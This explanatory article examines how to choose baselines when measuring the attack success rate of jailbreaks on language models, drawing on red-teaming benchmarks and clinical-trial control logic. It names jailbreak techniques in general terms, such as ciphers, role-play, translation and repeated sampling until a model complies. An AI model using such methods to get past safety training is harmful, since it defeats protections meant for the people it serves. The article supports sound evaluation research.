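# Choosing the baseline against which an attack on a language model is measured

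## What a baseline is in red-teaming research

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out whether someone could get it to produce what its developers tried to prevent. Its results used to be mostly qualitative, in the form of a list of weak points with examples. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift toward numbers. Researchers now routinely report the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack worked, and they use it to support large claims, such as that one model is safer than another, that a fix helped, or that a new attack works better than older ones.

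A baseline is the comparison condition in an experiment that tests an attack on a language model. Researchers give the same model the same requests without the attack, or with something simpler in its place. If the model still gives harmful answers, the attack does not account for all of its apparent successes. Papers differ a good deal on what counts as leaving the attack out, and the choice can change the conclusion.

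### Refusals and jailbreaks

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model has no consistent tendency to decline requests, so developers train it to do so. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the principal method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model toward outputs that human raters score well. Refusal training is the part of this training that deals with harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI traditionally trained models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the intent that a prompt implied. For GPT-5, the company moved to what it calls safe-completions, which reward helpful answers as long as their content stays within the safety policy. A model trained this way may answer a borderline question in general terms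 and leave out the dangerous detail, so the absence of a refusal no longer means that the safety training failed.

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks disguise the request by putting it in a cipher or in a language that is rare in the training data. Others surround it with examples of a compliant assistant, or break the task into pieces that look innocent on their own. Still others leave the wording alone and change the model's settings. Developers collect such attacks and train their models to withstand them. The *International AI Safety Report* describes this as a cat-and-mouse game in which many leading models now resist most well-known methods, but attackers keep finding new ones.

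That definition depends on the claim that the model "would normally refuse" the request without the attack. A researcher who never tries the request on its own has assumed this claim instead of checking it.

### The parts of a test

Nearly every jailbreak experiment has the same few parts. It starts with base prompts, which are harmful requests in the test set's original wording. AdvBench, a widely reused test set, has 520. An attack technique then changes the base prompt, the conversation around it or the model's settings. The target model, meaning the model or system under attack, responds, and a judge decides whether the response counts as a success for the attacker.

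The judge is often software. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 39 used a trained classifier, 35 used another language model with written instructions, 14 searched the response for stock refusal phrases and 13 used people, often in combination. These judges make mistakes and apply different thresholds for harm, sometimes enough to change which of two models looks weaker.

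The result is the attack success rate (ASR), which 66 of those 76 papers report. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is a little misleading, because ASR is usually the share of base prompts on which the attacker got what they wanted, not the share of individual attacks that worked. Suppose a technique generates 500 variants of one request and only one succeeds. Under a common way of counting, that request counts as a full success, and the 499 failures don't affect the figure.

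Models may also answer some base prompts without a jailbreak. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that one popular test set included a question about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places, and that GPT-4 readily answered it with no jailbreak. Every technique tested on that set is therefore credited with a success it did not cause. For their own set of 313 prompts, Souly and colleagues kept only requests that the latest models from the major providers refused at the time. That helps, but a prompt those models refused in 2024 may get an answer from another model, or from the same model on another day.

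### Why the same request gets different answers

At each step of a reply, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one from that distribution. Raising a setting called temperature makes less likely tokens come up more often, while at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one. At an ordinary temperature, two answers to the same question will usually differ in wording. Sometimes they differ in substance, and one is a refusal while the other is not.

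A little variation remains even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from an AI company, traces the main cause to how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round at each step, a different order can give a very slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can decide which one the model produces, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. Users can't control this because it depends on how many other people are using the service.

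In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt twenty times per model, with five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random draws) at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the twenty tries. When only the seed changed, the label varied on 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0 and on roughly 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0.

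The models behind those figures were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may be more consistent. Part of the variation also comes from the judge, which does not always give similar responses the same label. In the most detailed analysis, 89% of the requests concerning copyrighted text were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. The instability is concentrated in requests where the boundary between acceptable and forbidden is unclear, and a single refusal of such a request is weak evidence that the model will refuse it the next time.

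### One try or many

Because answers vary, a test has to set how many responses each base prompt gets and how to combine them. In one-shot success, the target model gives one response to each base prompt, and the judge rules on it. In best-of-K success, the model gives up to K responses, and the prompt counts as a success if the judge finds any of them harmful. K may be 5, 10, or several hundred. For example, the chart of attacks on major models in the *International AI Safety Report* counts an attack as successful if it works within 10 attempts.

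Both rules are valid, but they produce very different percentages from the same model. One-shot success is closer to the experience of somebody who asks once and gives up, while best-of-K describes a patient attacker. If a model answers a request one time in twenty, the request will nearly always look safe in a one-shot test, but over twenty attempts the model is more likely than not to answer at least once.

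Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 requests from AdvBench to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, without any attack. With one response per request, their strictest judge recorded no successes. With 100 responses per request, and the same model and wording, that judge recorded a success on 25 of the 50. An informal reading by hand gave a slightly lower figure, about 42%.

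Readers cannot rely on labels to identify the rule a paper used. Some papers call best-of-K success "Top-1". Chouldechova and colleagues note that another well-known paper uses the same term for a different quantity, the success rate of the single best attack template across all prompts. It is safest to check the number of responses per prompt and the rule for combining them, if the paper gives them.

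### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a team tests a new attack technique on 100 base prompts and the judge records 70 successes, an ASR of 70%. That figure alone doesn't show how much the technique contributed, which depends on how many of the prompts succeed when sent exactly as written. If only 5 do, the technique has raised the count by 65 and is powerful. If 65 do, it has raised the count by just 5, and the model would have complied with most of the prompts anyway.

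The missing quantity is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same prompts on the same model without the technique. If the number of successes rises from 65 without the attack to 70 with it, out of 100 prompts, the difference of 5 is only a net figure. Some prompts that worked when plain may fail under the attack, since an attack can garble a request or make the answer worse. The attack could have gained 5 prompts and lost none, or gained as many as 35 and lost 30, and we can't tell which from the two totals alone.

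Medicine has the same problem, and Chouldechova and colleagues base much of their argument on the parallel. A survival rate among treated patients means little until one knows how similar patients fared on the standard treatment. Red teamers can compare more directly than doctors, because a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it, but a researcher can send one prompt to one model with and without the technique, as often as the budget allows. Because outputs are random, a single response without the technique is only one of those the model might have given, so it gives a rough picture of the counterfactual.

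The simplest baseline is the unmodified base prompt, sent once. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, uses this kind of comparison in its jailbreak benchmark and calls the difference between a model's safety under normal conditions and under attack the "Resilience Gap". A repeated-sampling baseline also leaves the prompt unchanged but sends it as many times as the attack is allowed to try. Nguyen and colleagues recommend running it alongside the single attempt, with the same settings as the attack, to separate the effect of the extra attempts from the effect of the new wording.

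Other baselines change the prompt. Random alterations to the text test whether the technique's design matters or whether almost any change would work as well. A paraphrase in ordinary words tests whether rewording alone is enough. It may sometimes be enough, since Yuan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded request but refused a more malicious-sounding request for identical technical information. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) measures this sensitivity using groups of prompts that share one intent but differ in wording. An earlier attack can also serve as the baseline, to test whether the new technique improves on it.

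These choices can greatly change a technique's measured advantage. Suppose the invented attack with 70 successes had twenty tries at each prompt. Plain asking succeeds on 5 prompts with one try and on 50 with twenty, and an earlier attack, also with twenty tries, succeeds on 68. The technique's advantage is then 65, 20 or 2 points, depending on the baseline. All three figures are correct, but a paper that reported only the first would mislead most readers about how much the technique adds to plainly asking twenty times.

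### When a single example is enough

Red teaming needs no baseline when the question is whether a model can ever produce a certain harmful output, because one real instance is enough to answer it. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming a kind of "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism because nobody is trying to measure anything. Developers need specific examples of failure before they can train against them, and finding an unsuspected weakness is useful whether it appears once in ten tries or once in ten thousand.

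The example cannot establish why the failure happened. Even if a tester gets a harmful answer after spending an afternoon building an elaborate scenario, the plain request might have worked too, or might have worked on the fourth try. One success also does not show how reliably the method works on other requests and other models, as Nguyen and colleagues note. A claim that the scenario caused the answer, or that it works better than some other method, needs a comparison that a single transcript does not contain.

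## State the claim, then choose the baseline that tests it

An attack technique has an effect only in comparison with something else. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, pointed out that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, even if that other cause is only leaving things alone. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example that "the effect of aspirin" has no meaning until somebody specifies a comparison, such as 150 mg a day for five years against no aspirin. "The effect of this jailbreak" also needs a specified comparison. The right comparison depends on what the researcher wants to claim, so the claim has to come first. A team that starts from the easiest or most customary baseline may find that its experiment doesn't test the main claim in its abstract.

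### Two outcomes for each prompt

Statisticians write such comparisons in terms of potential outcomes. For each base prompt, let Y(attack) be 1 if the judge would record a success with the attack technique in use, and 0 if not. Let Y(baseline) be the same for the comparison condition. The effect of the attack on that prompt is

Y(attack) − Y(baseline)

This equals 1 if the prompt works only with the attack, −1 if it works only without the attack, and 0 if the attack makes no difference.

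A single response comes from either the attack or the baseline, so it shows only one of the two values being compared. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. People often get around it by assuming that nothing else changes between trials. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on concludes that the switch did it, but Holland notes that this would be much less convincing if the lamp had already been flickering on its own. When it is too risky to assume that nothing else changes, researchers can give the treatment to some units and the control to others, then compare the averages.

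A language model can receive the same prompt with and without the attack, but its responses can vary between runs, so a success with the attack or a refusal without it may be luck. *Causal Inference* covers this case by giving each individual a probability instead of a fixed outcome. For example, a patient might have a 90% chance of dying if treated and a 10% chance if not. A prompt likewise has a probability of success under each condition, and the attack's effect is the difference between the two. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which used GPT to simulate survey respondents, argues that the potential-outcomes framework is unnecessary because a model can receive the same prompt under both conditions. That goes too far for jailbreaks, since one response per condition is not enough to determine these probabilities.

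Providers also update their models, so an attack run on Monday may not be comparable with a baseline run on Friday. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), a study of how politeness affects the length of a model's answers, avoided this problem by sending the polite and less polite versions of each prompt at the same time.

The estimand, the exact quantity a study tries to estimate, is the average of Y(attack) − Y(baseline) over a stated set of prompts, on a stated version of the model, with a stated number of attempts in each arm. The number of attempts belongs in the definition because succeeding in one try and succeeding in 50 tries are different outcomes.

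The attack itself needs to be specified just as precisely. *Causal Inference* gives the example of a heart transplant that would save a patient under one surgeon and kill him under another, so "the effect of a transplant" has no single value. Many jailbreaks have the same problem because they are families of variants with adjustable wording or settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes to measure how much the choice of variant matters by subtracting the average ASR across variants from the best variant's ASR, then dividing by the best. If the best variant reaches 60% and the average is 15%, the result is 0.75, and a paper that reports only the 60% gives a rate four times the average.

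### Five claims and the baseline for each

Most claims about a new attack are versions of the five in this table.

| Claim | Baseline that tests it | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| The attack beats plain asking | The unmodified base prompt, sent once | Prompts, model version, judge |
| It beats mere persistence | The unmodified base prompt, sent as often as the attack may try | The above, plus the number of responses and the sampling settings |
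| Its special ingredient matters | A placebo control: random edits, paraphrases, or the attack without that ingredient | The above, plus how much of the text changes |
| It beats known attacks | The strongest earlier attacks, tuned for this model | The above except the amount of changed text, plus the effort spent on tuning |
| It gives an attacker something otherwise unavailable | Everything else the same attacker could do, taken together | The attacker's time, money and skill, and the usefulness of the answer |

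Claims that an attack works because of a special ingredient are the easiest to get wrong, because they have to be right about why the attack works as well as whether it does. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, give an example from outside red teaming. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% rate alone is not evidence of gender bias.

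Yang and colleagues explain that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, because it changes the vocabulary, the syntax and often the length along with the feature being studied. A jailbreak that wraps a request in a story does the same, so its success doesn't show that the story caused the model to comply. They compare choosing a reference edit to choosing a control condition in an experiment, and they used paraphrases that changed the same share of the text as the edit under study. When they rechecked an earlier medical study this way, only 5 of 120 tests reached significance. The stricter comparison still detected clear gender bias in how models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

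Yang and colleagues' figures for the medical questions count changes in any direction, so the measure needs adjusting for jailbreaks, where an attacker benefits only when a refusal becomes compliance. A paraphrase that moved ten prompts into compliance and ten out of it would have a large effect by their measure but leave ASR unchanged.

The claim that an attack provides something otherwise unavailable is the hardest in the table to support, because its baseline must include sources other than the target model. If a search engine or an unguarded open model would give the attacker an equally useful answer, the jailbreak has exposed a failure in the target model's training but given the attacker little.

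### One attack against five baselines

In this invented example, a team tests an attack on 100 base prompts, with up to 50 attempts per prompt, and the attack succeeds on 60 prompts. The team then runs five baselines on the same prompts and model, with the same judge.

| Baseline | Baseline ASR | Effect of the attack | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, once | 4% | +56 points | The whole procedure, extra attempts included, against asking once |
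| Plain request, 50 times | 35% | +25 points | What the technique adds to persistence |
| Random edits, 50 attempts | 48% | +12 points | What its design adds to arbitrary changes |
| Paraphrases, 50 attempts | 52% | +8 points | What it adds to ordinary rewording |
| Tuned earlier attack, 50 attempts | 63% | −3 points | What it adds to an attack that already exists |

Of the 56 points in the top row, 31 come from asking 49 more times, which anyone could do without knowing the technique. The team had to run the repeated requests to learn this, because they couldn't have worked it out from the 4% alone. If every prompt had the same 4% chance of success on each try, 50 tries would succeed on about 87% of prompts. The table shows 35%, which implies that a minority of prompts succeed fairly easily and most hardly ever do.

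A claim that the attack works because of a particular ingredient has 8 to 12 points of support, depending on which placebo the reader finds more convincing. That is still an effect, but it is much smaller than 56 points.

With 100 prompts, the −3 could easily be chance. Even a real deficit would not make the new attack redundant, because the two attacks may succeed on different prompts. The earlier attack fails on 37, and the new one might succeed on all of those or on none. The table therefore doesn't show whether the new attack gives anyone something they couldn't get otherwise. To find out, the team would have to list the prompts that only the new attack broke, then check whether the answers were available elsewhere.

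### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a more formal test of whether a comparison is meaningful. They imagine a new jailbreak with an ASR of 0.65 and an older one with 0.40. The difference describes what happened in those runs. Saying "the new jailbreak is better" also generalizes from these prompts to others and assumes that the measured quantity is what "better" should mean.

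To make such a claim testable, they ask researchers to specify a threat model with three parts. A success criterion defines which responses count as undesirable. A distribution of goals describes the harmful requests the study is meant to represent, and the test set is a sample from it. The conditions cover what the attacker knows and can do, such as whether they may develop the attack on the target model or must transfer it from another. Together with a rule for combining attempts, these parts define the estimand, which is the quantity that the attack success rate (ASR) estimates.

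The estimands have to be worth comparing, a requirement that Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Their analogy is a trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard one. Fewer patients survive three years than two on either drug, so the comparison favors the new drug even if it works no better. Enrolling more patients would only measure the wrong difference more precisely. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mismatch in a published comparison of jailbreaks, where one method had 392 responses to each prompt and the other had one.

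By this standard, the +56 in the invented example is acceptable as a claim that someone who runs the full procedure does 56 points better than someone who asks once. If a reader takes it as the effect of the attack's wording, the comparison is mismatched, like comparing two-year with three-year survival.

Comparisons between attacks can be incoherent even when the number of attempts is the same. Some attacks use a single template for every request, while others build a new one for each, which makes a high score easier to get. Some papers score an attack on the same prompts they used to develop it, and others use fresh ones. Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar weakness, because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the prompts. A model may fail more often on adult content than on hate speech only because the adult content prompts were easier for an attacker to get answered.

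The other requirement is measurement validity, meaning that the experiment measures the estimand it claims to measure. Mislabeled test prompts can undermine it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had classed as forbidden political activity under OpenAI's policy, and judged that compliance would clearly break the policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A judge that makes more mistakes on one arm than the other can also undermine validity, by making the arms appear to differ when they don't. Using the same prompts and judge throughout is therefore good practice but doesn't guarantee validity.

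### Control groups in clinical trials

For decades, drug researchers have had to choose what to compare a treatment with. The international guideline *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (ICH, 2000) sorts control groups into five types, and each has a counterpart in red teaming.

In a clinical trial with a no-treatment control, some patients receive nothing, and doctors follow them over the same period as the other patients. The closest counterpart in testing an attack on a language model is to send the unmodified prompt as many times as the attack is attempted. Sending it only once is more like having a control group that doctors stop observing after the first week.

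A placebo resembles the drug as closely as possible but lacks the active substance. Random edits, paraphrases and stripped-down versions of an attack all act as placebos, some better than others. A placebo can have an effect of its own, as when the drug-free base of a skin cream helps the skin. According to ICH, the trial can still measure the specific effect of the drug. By the same reasoning, paraphrases that succeed on 52% of prompts don't invalidate the invented experiment. The attack's margin over them is smaller because rewording accounts for part of its success, and comparing the paraphrases with the plain requests shows how much.

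In a dose-response trial, different groups take different doses. A red team can similarly run one attack with 1, 10 and 50 attempts, or vary how much the attack adds to the prompt. ICH recommends including a zero dose, because without one a flat result could mean that every dose works or that none does.

An active control is an existing treatment, which here means an earlier attack run in the same experiment. ICH's warnings about fairness apply almost unchanged. Just as a rival drug looks weak at too low a dose, an earlier attack looks weak with default settings or too few attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that a different response budget can even reverse the ranking of attacks. A trial also favors the new drug if many of the patients have already failed to respond to the old one, and a test set of prompts that an earlier attack could not break has the same bias. ICH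 suggests assigning such patients at random to the new drug or the one that did not work for them. With prompts it is simpler to run both attacks on all of them, so that the earlier attack is also retried on the prompts it failed to break.

External controls are patients from outside the trial, often from years before. The equivalent in red teaming is copying a rival attack's ASR from its original paper. ICH accepts external controls only where the effect is dramatic and the untreated course of the disease is highly predictable, and it warns that such trials tend to overestimate how well treatments work. In red teaming, a copied ASR could make the new attack look worse than it is if the provider has strengthened the model since the earlier paper, or better than it is if the earlier paper used a stricter judge.

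A trial can also fail to find an effect because it could not have detected one. ICH calls the ability to tell effective treatments from ineffective ones "assay sensitivity". A trial can lose it if, for example, the patients would have recovered anyway. Likewise, a test of an attack loses it if the model answers the prompts without any attack, because there is no room for improvement. If a new attack does no better than plain asking, a third arm with an attack of proven strength helps to show why. If that attack also does no better than plain asking, the problem is probably the test.

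A trial needs both a placebo and an active control to measure the size of an effect and also rank the treatments. Doctors can't always run such a trial, because withholding an effective treatment may harm patients. Red teams can compare prompts against both kinds of baseline without this problem, and are limited mainly by the work of generating and judging more responses.

### The worst-case objection

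Many security specialists would reply that averages don't matter, because an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to prevent every success. *CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark for cryptographic flaws in code written by language models, makes the same point about attackers and defenders.

The objection is correct about safety claims. A model isn't safe just because an attack adds only a few points on average, and developers can't ignore the invented attack just because an older one scores 3 points higher. If the invented attack gets the model to comply with even one seriously dangerous prompt that it refuses under every other attack, developers need to fix the vulnerability.

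Claims about what the technique contributed still need a baseline, and so do decisions about how to fix the model. If making the request plainly 50 times produces the same dangerous answer, training the model to recognize the attack's wording will leave the weakness in place.

A defender who cares about the worst case still needs a baseline, but compares a different outcome. *Causal Inference* notes that a causal effect can be a contrast between any summaries of the outcomes, though the mean is the most common choice. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes a suitable one, "union coverage", the share of prompts that at least one variant of an attack can break. A defender could calculate it across all known attacks together, with and without the new one, and the difference would be the new attack's contribution to the worst case. The number of attempts still matters.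 Twenty variants with 50 tries each make 1,000 attempts per prompt, so a fair baseline would also allow 1,000 attempts at plain asking.

How much a single failure proves depends on the question. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a reproducible harmful output is strong evidence that a model can produce such outputs, and that no number of clean results can provide comparable evidence that it can't. When the question is how often the model produces them, a single harmful output can favor the lower of two candidate rates. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or to half that many, and tests it on 520. The higher rate would produce about five harmful answers and the lower rate about three, so exactly one harmful answer would favor the lower rate by roughly seven to one. If the candidate rates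 were instead 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer would favor the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1, and a completely clean run would favor the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. The worst-case view is therefore most persuasive for rare and catastrophic harms, where a clean result on a benchmark of ordinary size provides very little evidence.

Kaur also shows why a high ASR can be uninformative about the model under test. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against both models with an acceptable level of risk and dangerous ones, its result doesn't help the tester tell which kind they have. If the rates were 10% and 90%, a single run would shift the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A tester who uses an attack to judge a model's safety therefore also needs a baseline from the same attack on a model whose safety they already accept.

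## Compare with the unmodified prompt

Sending each base prompt once, unmodified, estimates how often the target model would help someone who simply asked. This is a fair baseline for an attack that also gets one response per prompt.

This baseline needs only one more response per prompt. But it is easy to get wrong, either by changing something besides the attack between the two conditions or by choosing test prompts that make the baseline meaningless.

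### What to hold fixed

A study has to run the unmodified prompts and the attacks on the same version of the target model, which can be difficult when another company hosts it. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, selected ten models but could finish testing only eight because the hosting company changed its offering shortly afterward. Any safety filters around the model also have to match. For the safety index introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reaches proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models (those anyone can download) without separate safety classifiers. Either setup can support a baseline, but a study that sent the unmodified prompts to a bare model and the attacks to a filtered service would make the attacks look weaker than they are.

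Both arms should also use the same system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), temperature and other decoding settings. If an attack works by changing one of these, that change is the treatment, so the baseline should keep the ordinary value and match the attack in everything else.

Decoding settings affect the success rate of a single response more in some models than in others. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts on Llama 2 13B Chat and found that one-shot success stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. On the 7B version, success rose more noticeably with temperature. A researcher who has not run this check can't assume that a mismatch in decoding settings is harmless.

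Response length is easier to overlook. Chouldechova and colleagues cite HarmBench, another red-teaming benchmark, which found that the measured attack success rate falls as the target model's responses get longer. They doubt that extra text at the end of a harmful answer often makes it harmless, and suspect that the judge makes different errors on longer responses. The attack and the baseline should therefore have the same length limit. Even then, an attack that asks for a story may produce longer answers than a plain request does, so the actual lengths are worth reporting.

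The judge needs the same instructions and the same description of what the attacker wanted for both the unmodified prompt and the attack. In its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons gives the judge the base prompt along with each response, even when the target model saw a disguised version. Without the base prompt, the judge would have to work out the request from a cipher or a story before deciding whether the model had fulfilled it.

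### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons released version 0.5 of that benchmark in October 2025. It is a useful case because its whole design depends on the plain prompt. In *AILuminate Security* (2025), Goel, Parrish and colleagues took 1,200 base prompts in twelve hazard categories from a public MLCommons dataset and sent them unmodified to 39 open-weight text models. A judge labeled each model's single response to each prompt safe or unsafe. The team then transformed the same prompts with a range of known tactics, such as role-play, misdirection and translation, and the same judge labeled the new responses. They applied every tactic to every prompt, so no tactic was tested on an easier set.

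The main result is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe rate on plain prompts − safe rate under attack

Across the 39 models, the average safe rate fell about 20 points, from 79.89% on the plain prompts to 60.07% under attack. About 40% of responses under attack were unsafe, but so were about 20% of responses to the plain prompts. Reporting only the attack figure would have made the attacks' average effect look about twice as large as it was. All 39 models were less safe under attack, and 35 of them dropped at least one grade on the benchmark's five-grade scale.

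The gap is an average across tactics, whereas a determined attacker would look for the most effective one. All but one of the tactics lowered at least one model's safe rate by more than 30 points. The benchmark gives each tactic equal weight, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the less effective ones dampen the overall result. Adding more weak tactics would shrink the gap without making any model safer.

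Version 1.0 appeared in October 2026. It keeps the paired design and the formula but changes most of the rest.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Base prompts | 1,200 in 12 hazard categories | 264 in 11 hazard categories |
| Models | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Safe rate, plain prompts | 79.89% | 88.92% |
| Safe rate under attack | 60.07% | 81.35% |
| Resilience Gap | 19.81 points | 7.57 points |
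| Models safer under attack | 0 | 3 |

Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller gap as evidence that models have become more resistant, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all differ between the two versions. The three smaller models in version 1.0, with up to 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier result. For the overall average to be 7.57, the five larger models must have averaged slightly below zero. Eight models are too few to establish that size explains this difference.

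Version 1.0 also judges the plain prompts by a safety standard that MLCommons maintains for a separate benchmark. Maple and colleagues argue that when researchers define harm only for their own attack study, nobody can relate the baseline to the same model's results elsewhere. An outside standard also makes it harder for researchers to adjust the definition, even unintentionally, so that the attack looks more effective.

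### Test prompts that aren't harmful

A high success rate on unmodified prompts can mean that the model is unsafe or that the prompts are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examine this problem in a study by Chu and colleagues, who compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories based on major providers' usage policies. Without a jailbreak, 31% of the prompts succeeded on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% on Vicuna 7B. In some categories, including adult content, the rate was between 80% and 94%.

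The figure for Llama is suspicious, since Nguyen and colleagues' strictest judge recorded no successes when they sent AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B once each. The two studies used different judges, but the prompts are a simpler explanation. One of the adult content prompts asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues could find no reasonable reading of the providers' policies that prohibits answering them.

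Their review of the political prompts found a less obvious defect. Many of these prompts ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden, without supplying the details it would need to do it. When asked whether it could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups, Llama 3 said it could help and asked for more information. It also assumed the question was about marketing, because the prompt never mentioned politics. A judge that checks only for refusals would count this reply as a successful attack.

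Harmless prompts in the test set raise the ASR and lower the measured effect. Suppose 40 of 100 test prompts are harmless and the model always answers them, while the other 60 are harmful and it always refuses them when plain. If an attack gets answers to half of the harmful prompts, the study would report a baseline of 40%, an ASR of 70% and an effect of 30 points. On the harmful prompts alone, the baseline is 0%, the ASR is 50% and the effect is 50 points. Subtracting the baseline removes the harmless prompts from the count of successes but leaves them in the denominator.

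Researchers can avoid this problem by writing down, before any testing, what a harmful answer to each prompt would contain and which rule it would break. If nobody can describe such an answer, they should drop the prompt. Maple and colleagues removed the entire specialized advice category because their standard allowed full answers on medical, legal and similar topics as long as the model added a disclaimer. A jailbreak on those prompts would only remove the disclaimer, which is of no use to an attacker.

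Artificial Analysis is stricter and starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Its index leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgment. This makes a harmful answer easier to recognize, but readers can learn little from the results about disputed requests, where a model's behavior is likely to vary most.

### Floors and ceilings

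If a model already complies with 90% of plain prompts, no attack can raise the rate by more than 10 percentage points (a ceiling effect). If the model refuses every plain prompt, the measured effect can't be negative, even if the technique makes compliance less likely (a floor effect). A floor effect can also hide differences between attacks, because a nearly successful technique and a useless one both score zero if the model still refuses every prompt.

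Baselines vary a great deal between kinds of harm, which makes their gaps hard to compare. These are four of the eleven categories in version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark:

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain prompts | Unsafe under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
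| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

The unsafe rates under attack are almost the same for violent crimes and sexual content. The gaps differ mostly because the baselines differ, so the gap alone makes the attacks look highly effective for violent crimes and counterproductive for sexual content. Version 0.5 had a similar pattern. Safety dropped most for hate, where plain prompts were safest, and least for sexual content, where they were least safe.

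Maple and colleagues suggest that models refuse plain requests about violence so consistently that an attack has more refusals to overcome. They add that categories with a high baseline have less room to rise, but this can't explain much here, because a baseline of 20% still leaves about 80 points. A judge that mistakenly flags some safe answers under attack could also bring the rates measured under attack closer together.

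The baselines also come from small samples. Each category has 24 prompts run on eight models, which gives 192 plain responses, so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe answers. Any error in the baseline shifts the gap by the same amount in the opposite direction. A few more unsafe answers would barely affect a gap of 15 points, but the gap of −2.64 points for sexual content is only about five answers and could easily be chance.

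A paper should report the unsafe rate with and without the attack, along with the difference. Suppose an attack raises one model's unsafe rate from 2% to 20% and another's from 40% to 50%. The first model's rate rises more, but the second model gives unsafe responses more often with or without the attack. Ratios or odds would put the two changes on a different scale, but the baselines would matter just as much.

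### Prompts chosen because the model refused them

Deleting every prompt that the model answered doesn't fully correct a high baseline, because a single refusal doesn't show that the model would refuse again. The deletion removes prompts for which an attack deserves no credit, but some of the remaining prompts may also work without the attack.

If a team sends a model 100 prompts, each with a 10% chance of compliance every time it is sent, the model will answer about 10 and refuse about 90. If the team keeps only the 90 refused prompts, the recorded baseline is 0% by construction. But if the team sends those 90 again without an attack, the model will answer about nine of them, or 10%. A technique that does nothing would therefore appear to raise the success rate from 0% to 10%.

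Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When someone selects cases for an extreme result on a noisy measurement, the next measurement tends to be less extreme. If p is a prompt's chance of success on one plain attempt, the expected success rate when the team resends the prompts it kept is

sum of p(1 − p) ÷ sum of (1 − p)

with both sums taken over the original set. The size of the error depends on how random the individual prompts are. If 10 of the 100 prompts always succeed and 90 never do, the formula gives zero and the filter does no damage. If half never succeed and half succeed 20% of the time, it gives 8.9%. Requiring five refusals in a row before keeping a prompt would lower that to 4.9%, which is better but still not the 0% in the records.

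Souly and colleagues built their test set only from requests that leading models had refused. Anyone who uses it on those models still needs to collect new responses to the unmodified requests rather than assume a baseline of zero.

Maple and colleagues used a more elaborate filter for version 1.0. They started with about 12,000 public prompts and 12 models' responses to them. To show that a prompt could produce harmful content, they kept only those to which at least two models had responded unsafely. They then ranked the remaining prompts by how many models had responded safely, took the top 75 in each category, and had two reviewers choose 24 of those.

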